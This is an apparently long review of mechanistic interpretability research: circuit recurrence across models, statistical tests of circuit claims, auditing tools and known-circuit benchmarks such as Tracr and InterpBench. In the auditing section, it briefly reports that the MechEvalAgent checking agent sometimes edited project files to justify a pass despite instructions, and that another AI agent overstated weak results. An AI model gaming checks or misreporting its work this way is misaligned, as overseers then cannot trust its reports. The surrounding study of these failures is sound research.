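Even the weak version depended on an explanation that other researchers soon rejected. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander and colleagues (2023) analysed networks that had learned to combine shuffles and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where each matrix is a single number. Instead, the networks use cosets, which are equal-sized blocks of a group. On a six-hour clock, for example, {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5} are cosets, and so are the odd and even numbers. A network that narrows the answer to {2, 5} and to the odd numbers has identified it as 5. Cosets also produce the patterns that Chughtai and colleagues had measured in the networks' weights and outputs, so the recurrence of those patterns across networks could not show which explanation was right.

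The clock-face task (modular addition) also has more than one solution. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) describes two algorithms that both place the numbers on a circle. The "Clock" algorithm adds the two angles, which requires multiplication. The "Pizza" algorithm averages the two points and finds the answer from where the average falls inside the circle, which requires only absolute values. Training settings influence which algorithm a network learns, and one network can contain both.

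McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of a single method. They found that each neuron responds to an "approximate coset", a set of numbers that lie close together when one counts round the circle in steps of a fixed size. Groups of neurons with different step sizes jointly single out the answer, just as 5 is the only odd number in {2, 5}. This account predicts that in networks with learned embeddings or several hidden layers, the number of different step sizes grows only with the logarithm of n. McCracken and colleagues confirmed this for values of n that differed by orders of magnitude. These networks therefore share a general algorithm, though their algorithms differ in finer detail.

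### Heads that do the same job

Induction heads have the strongest record of recurring across language models. Catherine Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that these heads form after roughly 2 to 5 billion tokens of training in models of every size they studied. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Curt Tigges and colleagues repeated the finding in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, most of which formed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens.

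An induction head relies on an earlier head that attends to the previous token, and Trott chose this simpler kind of head for the experiment that accompanies his five ways of comparing circuits. He used nine random seeds of each of four Pythia models, with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. At 16 points in training, he gave each of the 36 models ten English stories of about 1,000 words and calculated every head's average attention to the preceding token:

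R = (A(2,1) + A(3,2) + … + A(n, n−1)) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of tokens in a sentence and A(i, j) is the share of attention from token i that the head gives to token j. If a head gives the preceding token 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 of its attention in a four-token sentence, R is 0.7. He then tracked the highest R of any head in each model.

That value rose sharply at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, in all four sizes. A single curve based only on the training step accounts for 95% of the variation across all the models (R² = 0.95). However, attention to the previous token starts low and ends high in every model, so any curve that rises at about the right time will explain most of the variation. But the trajectories were also very similar when compared in pairs, with an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. In the larger models,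 the rise started slightly earlier and was steeper, and the peak was higher.

Trott concludes that these heads form at consistent points in training across models, but not in consistent layers. In the smallest model, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 with some random seeds and layer 4 with others. Across model sizes, they tended only weakly to form in the middle layers. The models were trained on the same data with nearly the same set-up, which may explain some of the agreement in timing.

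Successor heads provide better evidence across model families. These heads turn an item in a sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) reports them in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters. The paper's test passes a word through the model's embedding and first MLP block, then directly through one head's value and output weights, and reads the resulting logits. For "Monday", a head succeeds if "Tuesday" scores higher than every other day. It counts as a successor head if it succeeds on more than half of the words in eight sequences, which include numbers up to 200, months and letters. The test needs no prompts, ablations or counterfactual inputs, so researchers can apply it to different models without most of the choices that make faithfulness scores hard to compare.

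Gould and colleagues then looked for the information these heads use. In Pythia-1.4B, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the outputs of the first MLP block and found ten features that correspond roughly to a number's last digit. The feature for 2, for example, is active for "2", "32", "second" and "February". A simple classifier trained to read the last digit of ordinary numbers also gave the right answer for 94 of 102 words from the other sequences. When the researchers edited the head's input for "fifth" by subtracting the feature for 5 and adding the feature for 7, the head produced "eighth". They report similar features in other models.

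The explanation is incomplete. When the new digit was larger than the old one, the edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 but only 53% for months, and they failed for days and letters. The heads also favour later items over earlier ones, which the digit features do not explain. Incrementing accounted for only 38% of the Pythia-1.4B head's measured benefit on passages from the model's training data, and much of the rest came from other tasks, such as completing acronyms. A shared test can therefore identify a function that heads in different models share, but not everything each head does.

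### The same algorithm with different heads

A whole circuit is harder to match across models than a single head. Tigges and colleagues followed circuits for four tasks through 300 billion tokens of training: IOI, greater-than, subject-verb agreement and choosing a pronoun that matches a person's name. At each saved checkpoint, they used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. In all the models that learned IOI, name mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in performance.

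The individual heads changed roles during training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The model's main successor head weakened late in training, while a head in the last layer increasingly performed the same function. Performance stayed steady throughout. Circuit size also varied, and larger models tended to have larger circuits.

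To check whether the algorithm had changed, Tigges and colleagues divided the IOI circuit into three steps. Name movers and copy suppression heads act on the output, S-inhibition heads steer the name movers, and heads that detect repetition feed into the S-inhibition heads. (Copy suppression heads reduce the probability of a name that the model is already likely to predict.) For each step, they ablated the named heads and divided the effect by the effect of ablating every head that could have contributed to that step. A score of 100% would mean that the named heads accounted for the whole effect.

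The scores stayed broadly stable during training in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act on the output. This is good evidence that the main steps persist, although a score just above 50% leaves nearly half of the effect to other heads. The models also differed in some details, such as Pythia-160M doing the task without the duplicate token heads that the other sizes used. The researchers tested the algorithm's stability only for IOI, so the other three tasks provide weaker evidence.

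The IOI circuit also recurs in GPT-2 medium. Wang and colleagues had taken only a preliminary look at this model, but Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) traced the circuit fully in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* and found all the main groups of heads. The main difference was a negative name mover head. These heads usually hurt performance in GPT-2 small, but one in GPT-2 medium attends only to the repeated name and makes that name less likely to be predicted, which makes it the most important head for the correct answer. Tigges and colleagues found that copy suppression heads also help in Pythia, so GPT-2 medium is more like Pythia than like GPT-2 small in this respect, and models in the same family can differ in such details.

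### The same heads after fine-tuning

Attention heads with the same numbers can play the same roles in two models if one model starts from the other's weights. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied Llama-7B and three fine-tuned versions of it. They used a seven-box version of the box task, in which the model names the object in a given box. Using path patching, they found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B. Some track the position of the requested box in the list, and others use that position to find the object and copy its name.

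Prakash and colleagues then tested the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models without adjustment, mean-ablating the other heads. Faithfulness here is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Full model's accuracy | Circuit's accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Nothing | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
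| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with a small set of added weights | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, with all weights adjustable | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

These scores are comparable because every row uses the same heads, prompts, ablation and formula. Random circuits of the same size had an accuracy of 0.01 or less, but they are an easy baseline to beat. Heads from another task's circuit would have been a harder baseline.

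Fine-tuning on arithmetic raised the full model's accuracy by 16 percentage points, but that of the original 72 heads by only 6 or 7. Prakash and colleagues also searched for circuits directly in the two arithmetic models and found circuits of 175 heads each, which included most of the original 72. The groups of heads kept their roles, and Llama-7B performed better when their activations were copied into it from a fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have strengthened the original mechanism and added more heads to it.

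Fine-tuning may change a circuit's connections more than its heads. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) compared the highest-scoring edges before and after fine-tuning. Most of the edges added or removed were in the middle layers, and the early layers changed little. Some of this change may be noise, since repeated searches of the same model also return different edges.

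### The same heads on another task

Merullo and colleagues also asked whether GPT-2 medium uses its IOI circuit for other tasks. In their "coloured objects" task, a prompt lists three objects with their colours, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. The prompts look nothing like IOI prompts, but both tasks require the model to pick one item from a list and copy it.

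They compared the most important 2% of heads for each task. The two circuits shared 25 of the 32 heads that appeared in either, a Jaccard index of 0.78. Both circuits detect a repeated word and end with mover heads that copy the answer. They differ mainly in the middle. In IOI, inhibition heads (called S-inhibition heads in the original study) steer the movers away from the repeated name. In the colour task, "content gatherer" heads collect information about the question and steer the movers towards the right colour. When the researchers blocked these heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about the same as guessing among the three colours. Blocking random heads from the same layers had almost no effect.

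Not every pair of tasks shows this overlap. Merullo and colleagues note that the greater-than circuit has essentially nothing in common with the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Besides counting shared heads, they tested whether the connection between inhibition heads and mover heads works the same way in the IOI and colour tasks. The full model is only 49.6% accurate on the colour task, where the inhibition heads are active but spread their attention over all the colours. If the connection does work the same way, making these heads attend to the two wrong colours should improve accuracy.

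As predicted, redirecting the attention of the three inhibition heads raised accuracy, to 81.5%, and made the mover heads pay less attention to the wrong colours. Redirecting the negative mover head as well raised accuracy to 93.7% without introducing new mistakes. Choosing where the heads should attend required knowing the answer, so this is not a way to repair the model. But it is strong evidence that the connection between inhibition and mover heads is reusable, because the effect of an intervention on one task was correctly predicted from a result on another.

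In the multilingual models mGPT and Gemma-2 2B, Franco and colleagues found that mostly the same heads and MLP blocks are active in every language they tested. In Gemma, however, the signals passing through these components form separate clusters for each language, a difference that would be missed by comparing only which components are active.

### A much larger model

The term "content gatherer" comes from *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), which examined how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, answers multiple-choice questions. The researchers chose an ability that smaller models lack. On a broad knowledge test with four options per question, Chinchilla gave the correct letter 68% of the time, while a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family did so 26% of the time, about the level of guessing. The smaller model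 reached 32% when the researchers scored the text of the answers instead of the letters, which suggests that it could identify some correct answers but could not match them to their letters.

The search methods worked at this scale. Lieberum and colleagues found 45 components (32 attention heads and 13 MLP blocks) that account for 80% of the total positive direct effect on the correct letter. Patching all of them together recovered most of the model's performance. Some are "correct letter" heads, which attend to the label of the right answer and copy it. Content gatherers supply these heads with information about which answer is right. Lieberum and colleagues studied the last stages of the circuit closely but have only preliminary evidence about the earlier ones.

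Lieberum and colleagues had more trouble explaining what information the correct letter heads use. They showed that three dimensions of each head's queries and keys were enough to preserve its performance, and guessed that these represent "the Nth item in a list". If so, the heads should work equally well with any labels. Changing the punctuation or removing the introductory sentence made no significant difference. But when random letters replaced A, B, C and D, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss (a measure of the model's prediction error). With numbers as labels, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, but this result is hard to interpret because the full model also did poorly. They concluded that the heads use a partly general signal for list position, along with something specific to the usual letters.

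This explanation failed on new prompts in the same model, before anyone had tested it on another. The methods for finding components scaled to Chinchilla better than the explanation of what those components do.

### Evidence from 2026

Recent comparisons between model families have given mixed results. *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses gradients to group tasks by the computations they seem to share. The groups for Pythia-160M are nearly identical to those for GPT-2 small, including one for comparing numbers and another for subject-verb agreement. But the nine Pythia heads that were supposed to support many tasks had an appreciable effect on only two, both involving gendered pronouns, and random sets of heads did at least as well on those two. The paper suggests that the shared computation may happen in later layers of Pythia, or that Pythia's noisier gradients make the method less reliable, but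 the published results do not show which explanation is right.

Sun and Toneva's comparison of GPT-2 and Pythia models on IOI also gives reason to doubt that circuit findings transfer between model families, although Tigges and colleagues had found the main steps of the GPT-2 circuit in Pythia. Both results could be right, since two models can follow the same broad steps but represent the intermediate information differently.

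*What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models that write computer code, argues that researchers should stop treating universality as a single yes-or-no question. It found that the ranking of how much different languages share is consistent across models, but the amount is not. It also points out that comparing models using sparse autoencoders is difficult because each model gets its own dictionary of features, and the correspondence between features in different dictionaries isn't known in advance.

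### Which level of description carries over?

Descriptions of what a component does, as with induction heads and successor heads, have carried over best, followed by descriptions of algorithms. The main steps of the indirect object identification (IOI) algorithm recur across sizes of Pythia and in two sizes of GPT-2, but the details vary. In the small networks, whether an algorithm counts as recurring can depend heavily on the level of detail at which it is compared.

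A list of heads is useful mainly for the model it came from and fine-tuned versions of that model. Merullo and colleagues showed that it can help explain another task in the same model, but it doesn't show which heads matter in a model trained from a new seed. It may even become inaccurate as training continues. Edges transfer least well, since Makou and colleagues found that they vary even between searches of a single model. A researcher who wants to extend a finding should therefore state the function and the order of the steps, and treat the heads and edges as one model's implementation.

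The evidence for this ranking comes mostly from GPT-2, Pythia and early Llama models, nearly all with fewer than 13 billion parameters. Pythia is used most because its developers released many sizes, seeds and training checkpoints, but similar findings within one model family are weaker evidence than similar findings across independently built models.

The choice of tasks probably makes recurrence look more common than it is. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that even small models could learn, and they acknowledge that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms. Some abilities are also absent in small models. For example, smaller versions of Chinchilla lack the large model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions, so they have no circuit for it that could recur in the large model. The language-model tasks in these studies also only require predicting a single token, so they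 provide no direct evidence about whether mechanisms for longer reasoning or planning recur.

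## What should a case study test and report?

Circuits are hard to compare, or to extend to other models, partly because of how researchers carry out and describe each study. Researchers could reduce this difficulty without building a benchmark, by testing each circuit against more alternatives and stating exactly what they tested.

### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotional content, because the researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about 500 of every 10,000 spots will pass by chance.

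*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has the same problem. Its demonstration uses BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, with random weights, so the network has learned nothing. When the network processed 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its internal activity still correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier could partly predict the review's sentiment from that activity.

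The standard correction should remove the correlations, as it did for the salmon. Other false positives would survive because they are well above chance. A random network still responds differently to different words, so a classifier can succeed using information that was already in the text. The paper also cites Heap and colleagues, who found in 2025 that sparse autoencoders (networks that rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary) extract apparently interpretable features from randomly initialised transformers.

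The obvious control is to run the same method on randomised copies of the network. If B is the number of copies and k is the number that score at least as high as the trained network, then

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

Suppose a circuit in the trained model has a faithfulness of 0.85. If none of 20 randomised copies of the model yields a circuit at least as faithful, p is 1/21 (about 0.048). If two of them do, p is 3/21 (about 0.14), and the 0.85 is weak evidence that the method has found anything the model learned. Chen and colleagues' three-edge IOI circuit needs this comparison with randomised copies.

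However, a network with random weights is a weak control, because training changes almost everything about a network. Stricter controls randomise a single block, rotate the activations at the layer under study, or use a checkpoint from partway through training. None requires retraining, and several need at most one forward pass.

The paper's larger proposal is to treat every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions about the model the explanation should answer, which explanations they considered, and how they measure error. The best explanation e is the one with the smallest average error:

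L(e) = average over questions q of D(model's answer to q, e's answer to q)

Faithfulness fits this pattern. The candidates are subgraphs, and D is often the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the model's. Researchers would report the error with its uncertainty, along with all the candidates that tied for best. A new kind of intervention might break such a tie, but random controls can't, because two rival circuits in one trained model may both outperform anything in a random network. Dropping awkward questions never helps to separate the candidates, because it can only add to those that answer every remaining question correctly.

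### Comparing a circuit with random circuits

A circuit can also be compared with other subgraphs of the same trained model. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) describe an ideal circuit as one that performs as well as the model, contains everything the task needs and has no unnecessary edges. They wrote a strict test for each property.

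The *equivalence* test compares the circuit with the full model prompt by prompt. If the two are equally good, each should score higher about half the time:

|P(circuit scores higher) − 1/2| < 0.1

The circuit therefore has to score higher than the model on between 40% and 60% of prompts. The size of the difference doesn't count, so a circuit that scores slightly below the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores far above it on half the prompts and below it on the other half passes.

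To test *independence*, Shi and colleagues ablate the circuit and keep the rest of the model. If the circuit held everything relevant to the task, the ablated model's scores should be statistically independent of the full model's.

The test for *minimality* removes one edge from the circuit and measures how much the score changes. To judge whether that change is large, it adds a random path to the circuit, removes one of the new edges and measures the change again, repeating this 1,000 to 10,000 times. It assumes the random paths are irrelevant to the task. Removing a real edge should change the score more than removing 90% of the random edges does, and the circuit fails if any edge clearly falls short of this.

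They applied the three tests to two circuits compiled with Tracr, where the correct circuit is known, and to four that researchers had found by hand.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

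The IOI and greater-than circuits come from GPT-2 small and the other two from toy transformers, so model size may explain part of the pattern. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and about half of the greater-than circuit's edges with little loss of faithfulness.

Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than it looks, because a circuit passes when the test does not detect a difference or a dependence, which is more likely with fewer prompts. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass.

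The published circuits did well on easier tests that compared them with random circuits. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, presumably because even a random circuit that large usually lacks something important. Ablating any of the four published circuits did more damage than ablating a random circuit of the same size drawn from the rest of the model.

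A study that reports only how much removing a circuit reduces the model's performance could be measuring a side effect of the values used to replace the circuit's activations. In one result, for IOI and greater-than, replacing all of the model's activations with values from an altered prompt reduced faithfulness less than replacing only the circuit's. This anomaly disappeared under zero ablation.

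### Writing a claim that others can compare

More testing won't help much if the claim is vague. Lin and Liu want every paper that makes a causal claim to say so in the abstract and to name the strategy that supports it. The main text would list the assumptions behind the claim, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusions change if the assumptions fail. Their evidence that papers don't do this is weaker than it sounds, because the coders who checked 30 papers saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which wouldn't normally include a section on assumptions. But their argument for these practices doesn't depend on how many papers already follow them.

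In their example, the IOI study, Wang and colleagues would have had to state the assumptions that their circuit includes every pathway for the task, that patching doesn't activate parallel pathways, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. The backup name movers contradict the second assumption. Stating that assumption would have warned readers that ablating a name mover understates what it normally does.

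A typical loose version of the IOI claim is "GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects with a circuit of 26 heads, which recovers 87% of its performance." Here is a version that another researcher could compare with a different result:

> On prompts from 15 templates that name two people and repeat one, GPT-2 small gives the unrepeated name a logit 3.56 higher, on average, than the repeated one. We list 26 attention heads and the token positions where each one acts. When we replace the outputs of all other heads with their means over prompts from the same templates with three unrelated names, the difference falls to 3.10, or 87% of the original. A 13-head circuit does about as well, so this test does not favour the 26-head circuit over the smaller one. We ablated whole heads and did not test the connections between them.

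The rewritten claim specifies the components, the intervention and the outcome. It does not cover edges, because ablating edges gives a very different score. It still lacks the number of prompts behind each mean, a margin of error, and the scores of random sets of 26 heads on the same test. It should also report how ablating the 26 heads affects performance on other tasks, since Li and Subramani found that circuits made of heads and MLP blocks are often not specific to their task.

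Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, add that a claim should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They imagine a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish with the masculine "el", and a neuron that is active whenever it does. If all the doctors in the test sentences are men and all the men are doctors, the neuron could represent either the profession or the gender. Only the first would show that the model is biased. More sentences of the same kind can't show which it represents, but a sentence about a male teacher could.

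Extending a claim to other models requires a prediction about models the researcher hasn't examined. For IOI, the prediction might be that a GPT-2 trained from a new seed will have at least one late head that attends to the unrepeated name and copies it. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes registering such predictions before generating the test data, then testing them blind on held-out models. This would prevent a researcher from finding a vaguely similar head afterwards and calling it a match.

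### Grading published claims

The website Mechanistic Validity applies a long list of criteria to existing studies, grouped into five kinds of validity: construct (whether the thing named is a coherent object), internal (whether the evidence shows that it produces the behaviour), external (whether interventions have the expected effects in a range of settings), measurement (whether the measurements are reliable), and interpretive (whether the interpretation stays within the evidence). A claim's grade depends on the weakest of the five.

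Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* page covers 13 claims. Two claims about toy models have the top grade, "validated", and the claim about induction heads has the next, "triangulated". Seven claims, including those about IOI, greater-than and successor heads, are only "causally suggestive", and the other three are "proposed".

These grades deserve little weight on their own, because the site names no authors and its pages contain inconsistencies and errors. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* page rates the greater-than circuit one grade higher than the overview does. The *Case Study* of the IOI circuit reports that ablating the circuit reduces the logit difference by 87%, but 87% is the share that remains when everything else is ablated. The same page lists tests of the circuit in GPT-2 medium and Pythia as missing, although Merullo et al. and Tigges et al. have done that work.

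The page has a useful grid, though, with three circuits to ablate down the side and four tasks to measure across the top. Only one of the 12 cells is filled in, the one for how ablating the IOI circuit affects IOI. Until someone measures the others, it is hard to tell whether the circuit is specific to IOI or a part of the model that many tasks need.

### Checking the work afterwards

Peer review rarely catches problems like these. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) cites two conflicting accounts of how small networks learn group operations, one based on matrix multiplication and the other on cosets. Both passed peer review. Wilson Wu and colleagues later found each partly right, but the original experiments had used methods too different to compare directly.

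Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where anyone could attach replications, failed replications and criticisms to a paper at any time. Much of this material is now scattered across forum threads and chat servers, where it is easily lost. Practices that proved useful, such as testing a patching result with several sets of prompts, would become written guidelines. Auditors could also trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions it relies on. The platform would work only if enough researchers used it, and Lan and colleagues offer no evidence yet that enough would.

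Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) use AI to do some of the checking in *The Story is Not the Science*. Their system, MechEvalAgent, uses Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to rerun a study's code, check whether the conclusions follow from the results, and test whether the findings hold for new data or another model. They tried it on 30 projects, 20 produced by AI research agents and 10 by people.

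In one project, an AI agent replicated the IOI study and concluded that the results strongly supported the hypothesis, even though its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's logit difference. In another project, on acronyms, the report gave a correlation of 0.66, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72. The original code had an undisclosed restriction to the first 20 examples.

MechEvalAgent agreed with human judges on more than 80% of checks. It caught 67 of the 87 failures the humans found and flagged 51 they had missed. When Bai and colleagues stopped it from running the code, or from seeing the code at all, agreement fell to about 45% on average, so most of its value comes from rerunning the experiments. It usually took less than half an hour on an AI-generated project and about an hour on a human-written one, while the human judges averaged 2.2 hours per project.

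The human assessments are a weak basis for comparison because the judges were three of the researchers who built the system, and only one of them assessed each project. Nobody knows how often two judges would have agreed. MechEvalAgent ran three times and recorded a failure if any run found one, which gave it more chances to spot problems. In early trials, it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, despite instructions not to. Some of its tests of generality only checked whether the early layers of another model had a broadly similar function, which the human judges thought was not enough.

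Shared software can prevent some inconsistencies. CircuitKIT, which Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) describe in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, stores every circuit in the same format, recording the task, the model, the circuit-finding method and its settings, the level of detail and each component's score. It includes 13 methods and can run any resulting circuit through the same six diagnostics. Six of the methods have been tested on four model families, but the other seven only on IOI in GPT-2. The common format makes it easy to compare two circuits under identical conditions, but researchers still have to decide which conditions suit their question, and their results could agree merely because they all used the default settings.

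### The burden on exploratory work

Fixed rules could slow down a young field. The IOI study was useful partly because Wang and colleagues followed up unexpected findings, such as the backup heads, which no checklist written in advance would have included.

Most of these proposals allow for this. *Dead Salmons* exempts work meant to generate hypotheses. Lin and Liu would apply their rule only to papers that use causal language, and want reviewers to reject boilerplate lists of assumptions. Lan and colleagues want guidelines to set minimum requirements and remain open to revision, and warn against treating a passed checklist as proof of quality.

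These checks also differ a lot in how much work they take. Reporting the settings that Sheng and Fu recommend adds about a paragraph to a paper, and researchers can compute a margin of error from activations they have already saved. Shi and colleagues' minimality test requires thousands of extra ablations, which is easy on GPT-2 small but takes a lot of compute on a large model. Testing a prediction on newly trained models takes the most work, and is necessary only for claims about models in general.

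The exemption for exploratory work is reasonable as long as later researchers remember that the work was exploratory, but with circuits they often haven't. Shi and colleagues tested hand-found circuits that researchers had already used as ground truth for judging automated circuit-finding methods. A method that correctly left out the unnecessary fifth of the IOI circuit's edges would have scored lower for doing so.

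## How are models with known circuits built and used?

To test a circuit-finding method, researchers need to know which circuit it should find. Circuits found by hand are a poor reference, partly because they are based on patching and ablation, the same kind of evidence the automated methods use. Makou and colleagues note that no combination of method and metric recovers the whole published IOI circuit. The methods may be missing components, or the published circuit may be wrong, and researchers can't tell which from the IOI results.

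In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tested how well Wang and colleagues' circuit in GPT-2 small separates the components that matter from those that don't. They replaced each component's output with its value on another prompt and counted how often the model's answer changed. Excluding the first MLP block, replacing a component in the circuit changed the answer 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for a component outside it. However, some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it. Replacing the first MLP block changed the answer 99.9% of the time, but the circuit doesn't include it because Wang and colleagues did not study it.

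Known-circuit models avoid this problem because researchers build or train them to carry out a task with particular components. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compares working without such models to designing a microscope with nothing familiar to look at.

### From program to weights

Tracr compiles programs written in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing) into transformers. Gail Weiss and colleagues published RASP in 2021, and its operations roughly match what a transformer's components can do. Each RASP variable holds one value for every token position. If the input is "hello" and each letter is a token, the variable `tokens` holds h, e, l, l, o and `indices` holds 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.

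An elementwise operation changes the value at each position independently of the others, as an MLP block does. Tripling `indices`, for example, gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12. A select-aggregate operation moves information between positions, as an attention head does. "Select" chooses the positions each output uses, and "aggregate" averages their values. Suppose the values are 10, 20 and 30, and the program selects the first position for the first output, none for the second, and the first two for the third. The outputs are then 10, 0 and 15.

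The program mentioned earlier, which computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x", needs only these two kinds of operation. Given "xacx", an elementwise operation marks each "x" with 1 and every other character with 0, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. A select-aggregate operation then averages the marks up to and including each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Tracr converts a program into a transformer in six steps:

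1. Draw the program as a graph with one node per operation.
2. List every value that each variable could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the input length are limited.
3. Translate each elementwise operation into an MLP block and each select-aggregate operation into an attention head, using a library of hand-designed parts.
4. Assign these parts to layers so that each comes after the parts it depends on.
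5. Give each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, which no other variable uses.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

The compiled "x" program has a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the running proportion. One MLP block and one attention head perform the whole computation. The standard layout also requires an attention layer before them and an MLP block after them, but these do nothing.

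Writing RASP programs by hand is slow, so for *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) asked a version of GPT-4 to write programs for 121 simple algorithms. The model wrote 49 of them correctly, and they wrote the rest themselves. They checked each program and the transformer compiled from it on 1,000 examples. Most of the programs have around six RASP functions, though the longest has 43.

Compiled transformers look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and their variables never share dimensions, whereas trained networks seem to pack many features into the same dimensions. Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that methods which work on trained transformers should also work on compiled ones, but that the reverse may not hold. They therefore recommend using their models to test methods but not to develop them. Lindner and colleagues likewise call success on compiled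 models "a minimum bar".

Lindner and colleagues also tried to make compiled models more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The "x" program still worked almost perfectly with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A compressed sorting program was nearly always right too, but its layers' outputs no longer matched those of the original (average cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match). The original model has a separate dimension for each place in the sorted list that a number could move to, while the compressed model seems to store the place as a single quantity. Even this restricted training changed how the model worked, so the program no longer reliably described its computation.

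### Training a network to follow an algorithm

Interchange intervention training (IIT), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a network while holding it to a given algorithm. The researcher first pairs each variable in the algorithm with one or more components of the network. An interchange intervention is activation patching, with b for the base input that the network runs on and s for the source input that supplies the replacement value. IIT makes the matching swap in the algorithm and penalises the network if the two outputs differ:

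L_IIT = sum over b and s of Loss( H(b, with V from s), N(b, with Π(V) from s) )

Here H is the algorithm, N is the network, V is a variable in the algorithm, and Π(V) is the part of the network the researcher paired with V. Loss is any standard measure of the difference between two outputs. In the "x" program, suppose the marks come from the source input "aaaa". The marks are then all 0, so the algorithm outputs 0 at every position, whatever the base input. The network should also output 0 at every position when the MLP block paired with the marks takes its values from "aaaa".

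IIT's weakness is that it never intervenes on components with no counterpart in the algorithm. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a three-component network that has to compute 3x + 2, where only one component is in the intended circuit. Suppose, with numbers invented here, that component A computes 3x + 2, B computes x, C computes −x, and the network outputs their sum.

| Base input 1, source input 4 | A | B | C | Output |
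|---|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | 5 | 1 | −1 | 5 |
| A from the source | 14 | 1 | −1 | 14 |
| B from the source | 5 | 4 | −1 | 8 |

The network gives the right answer when nothing is swapped. It also passes the IIT test, since the algorithm returns 14 for an input of 4. But swapping B changes the answer from 5 to 8, even though B is supposed to be outside the circuit, so an answer key that listed only A would be wrong for this network.

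Gupta and colleagues' strict version (SIIT) adds a second loss, which penalises the network if swapping an unpaired component U moves the output away from the correct answer for the base input, y_b:

L_strict = sum over b and s of Loss( y_b, N(b, with U from s) )

In the table, this loss would compare 8 with 5 and push the network to stop using B. A third loss rewards correct answers when nobody intervenes.

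Swapping one unpaired component at a time can miss backups. For the later models in their collection, Gupta and colleagues therefore selected each unpaired component with 50% probability and swapped all the selected ones at once.

### The InterpBench models

InterpBench is a collection of 86 transformers trained in this way. Gupta and colleagues count 85 that follow Tracr programs, mostly from TracrBench, and one that follows a simplified IOI circuit (later users count 84 and two). The layers have up to four attention heads, more than the circuits need, so every model has some heads that a method should reject. The 16 models in the main evaluation were trained until they passed every swap in a validation set, for both paired and unpaired components.

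In networks that Gupta and colleagues trained without the strictness loss, swapping components outside the circuit often changed the answer. With the loss, swapping any one outside component changed at most 9% of answers, and in 12 of the 16 models the largest effect rounded to zero.

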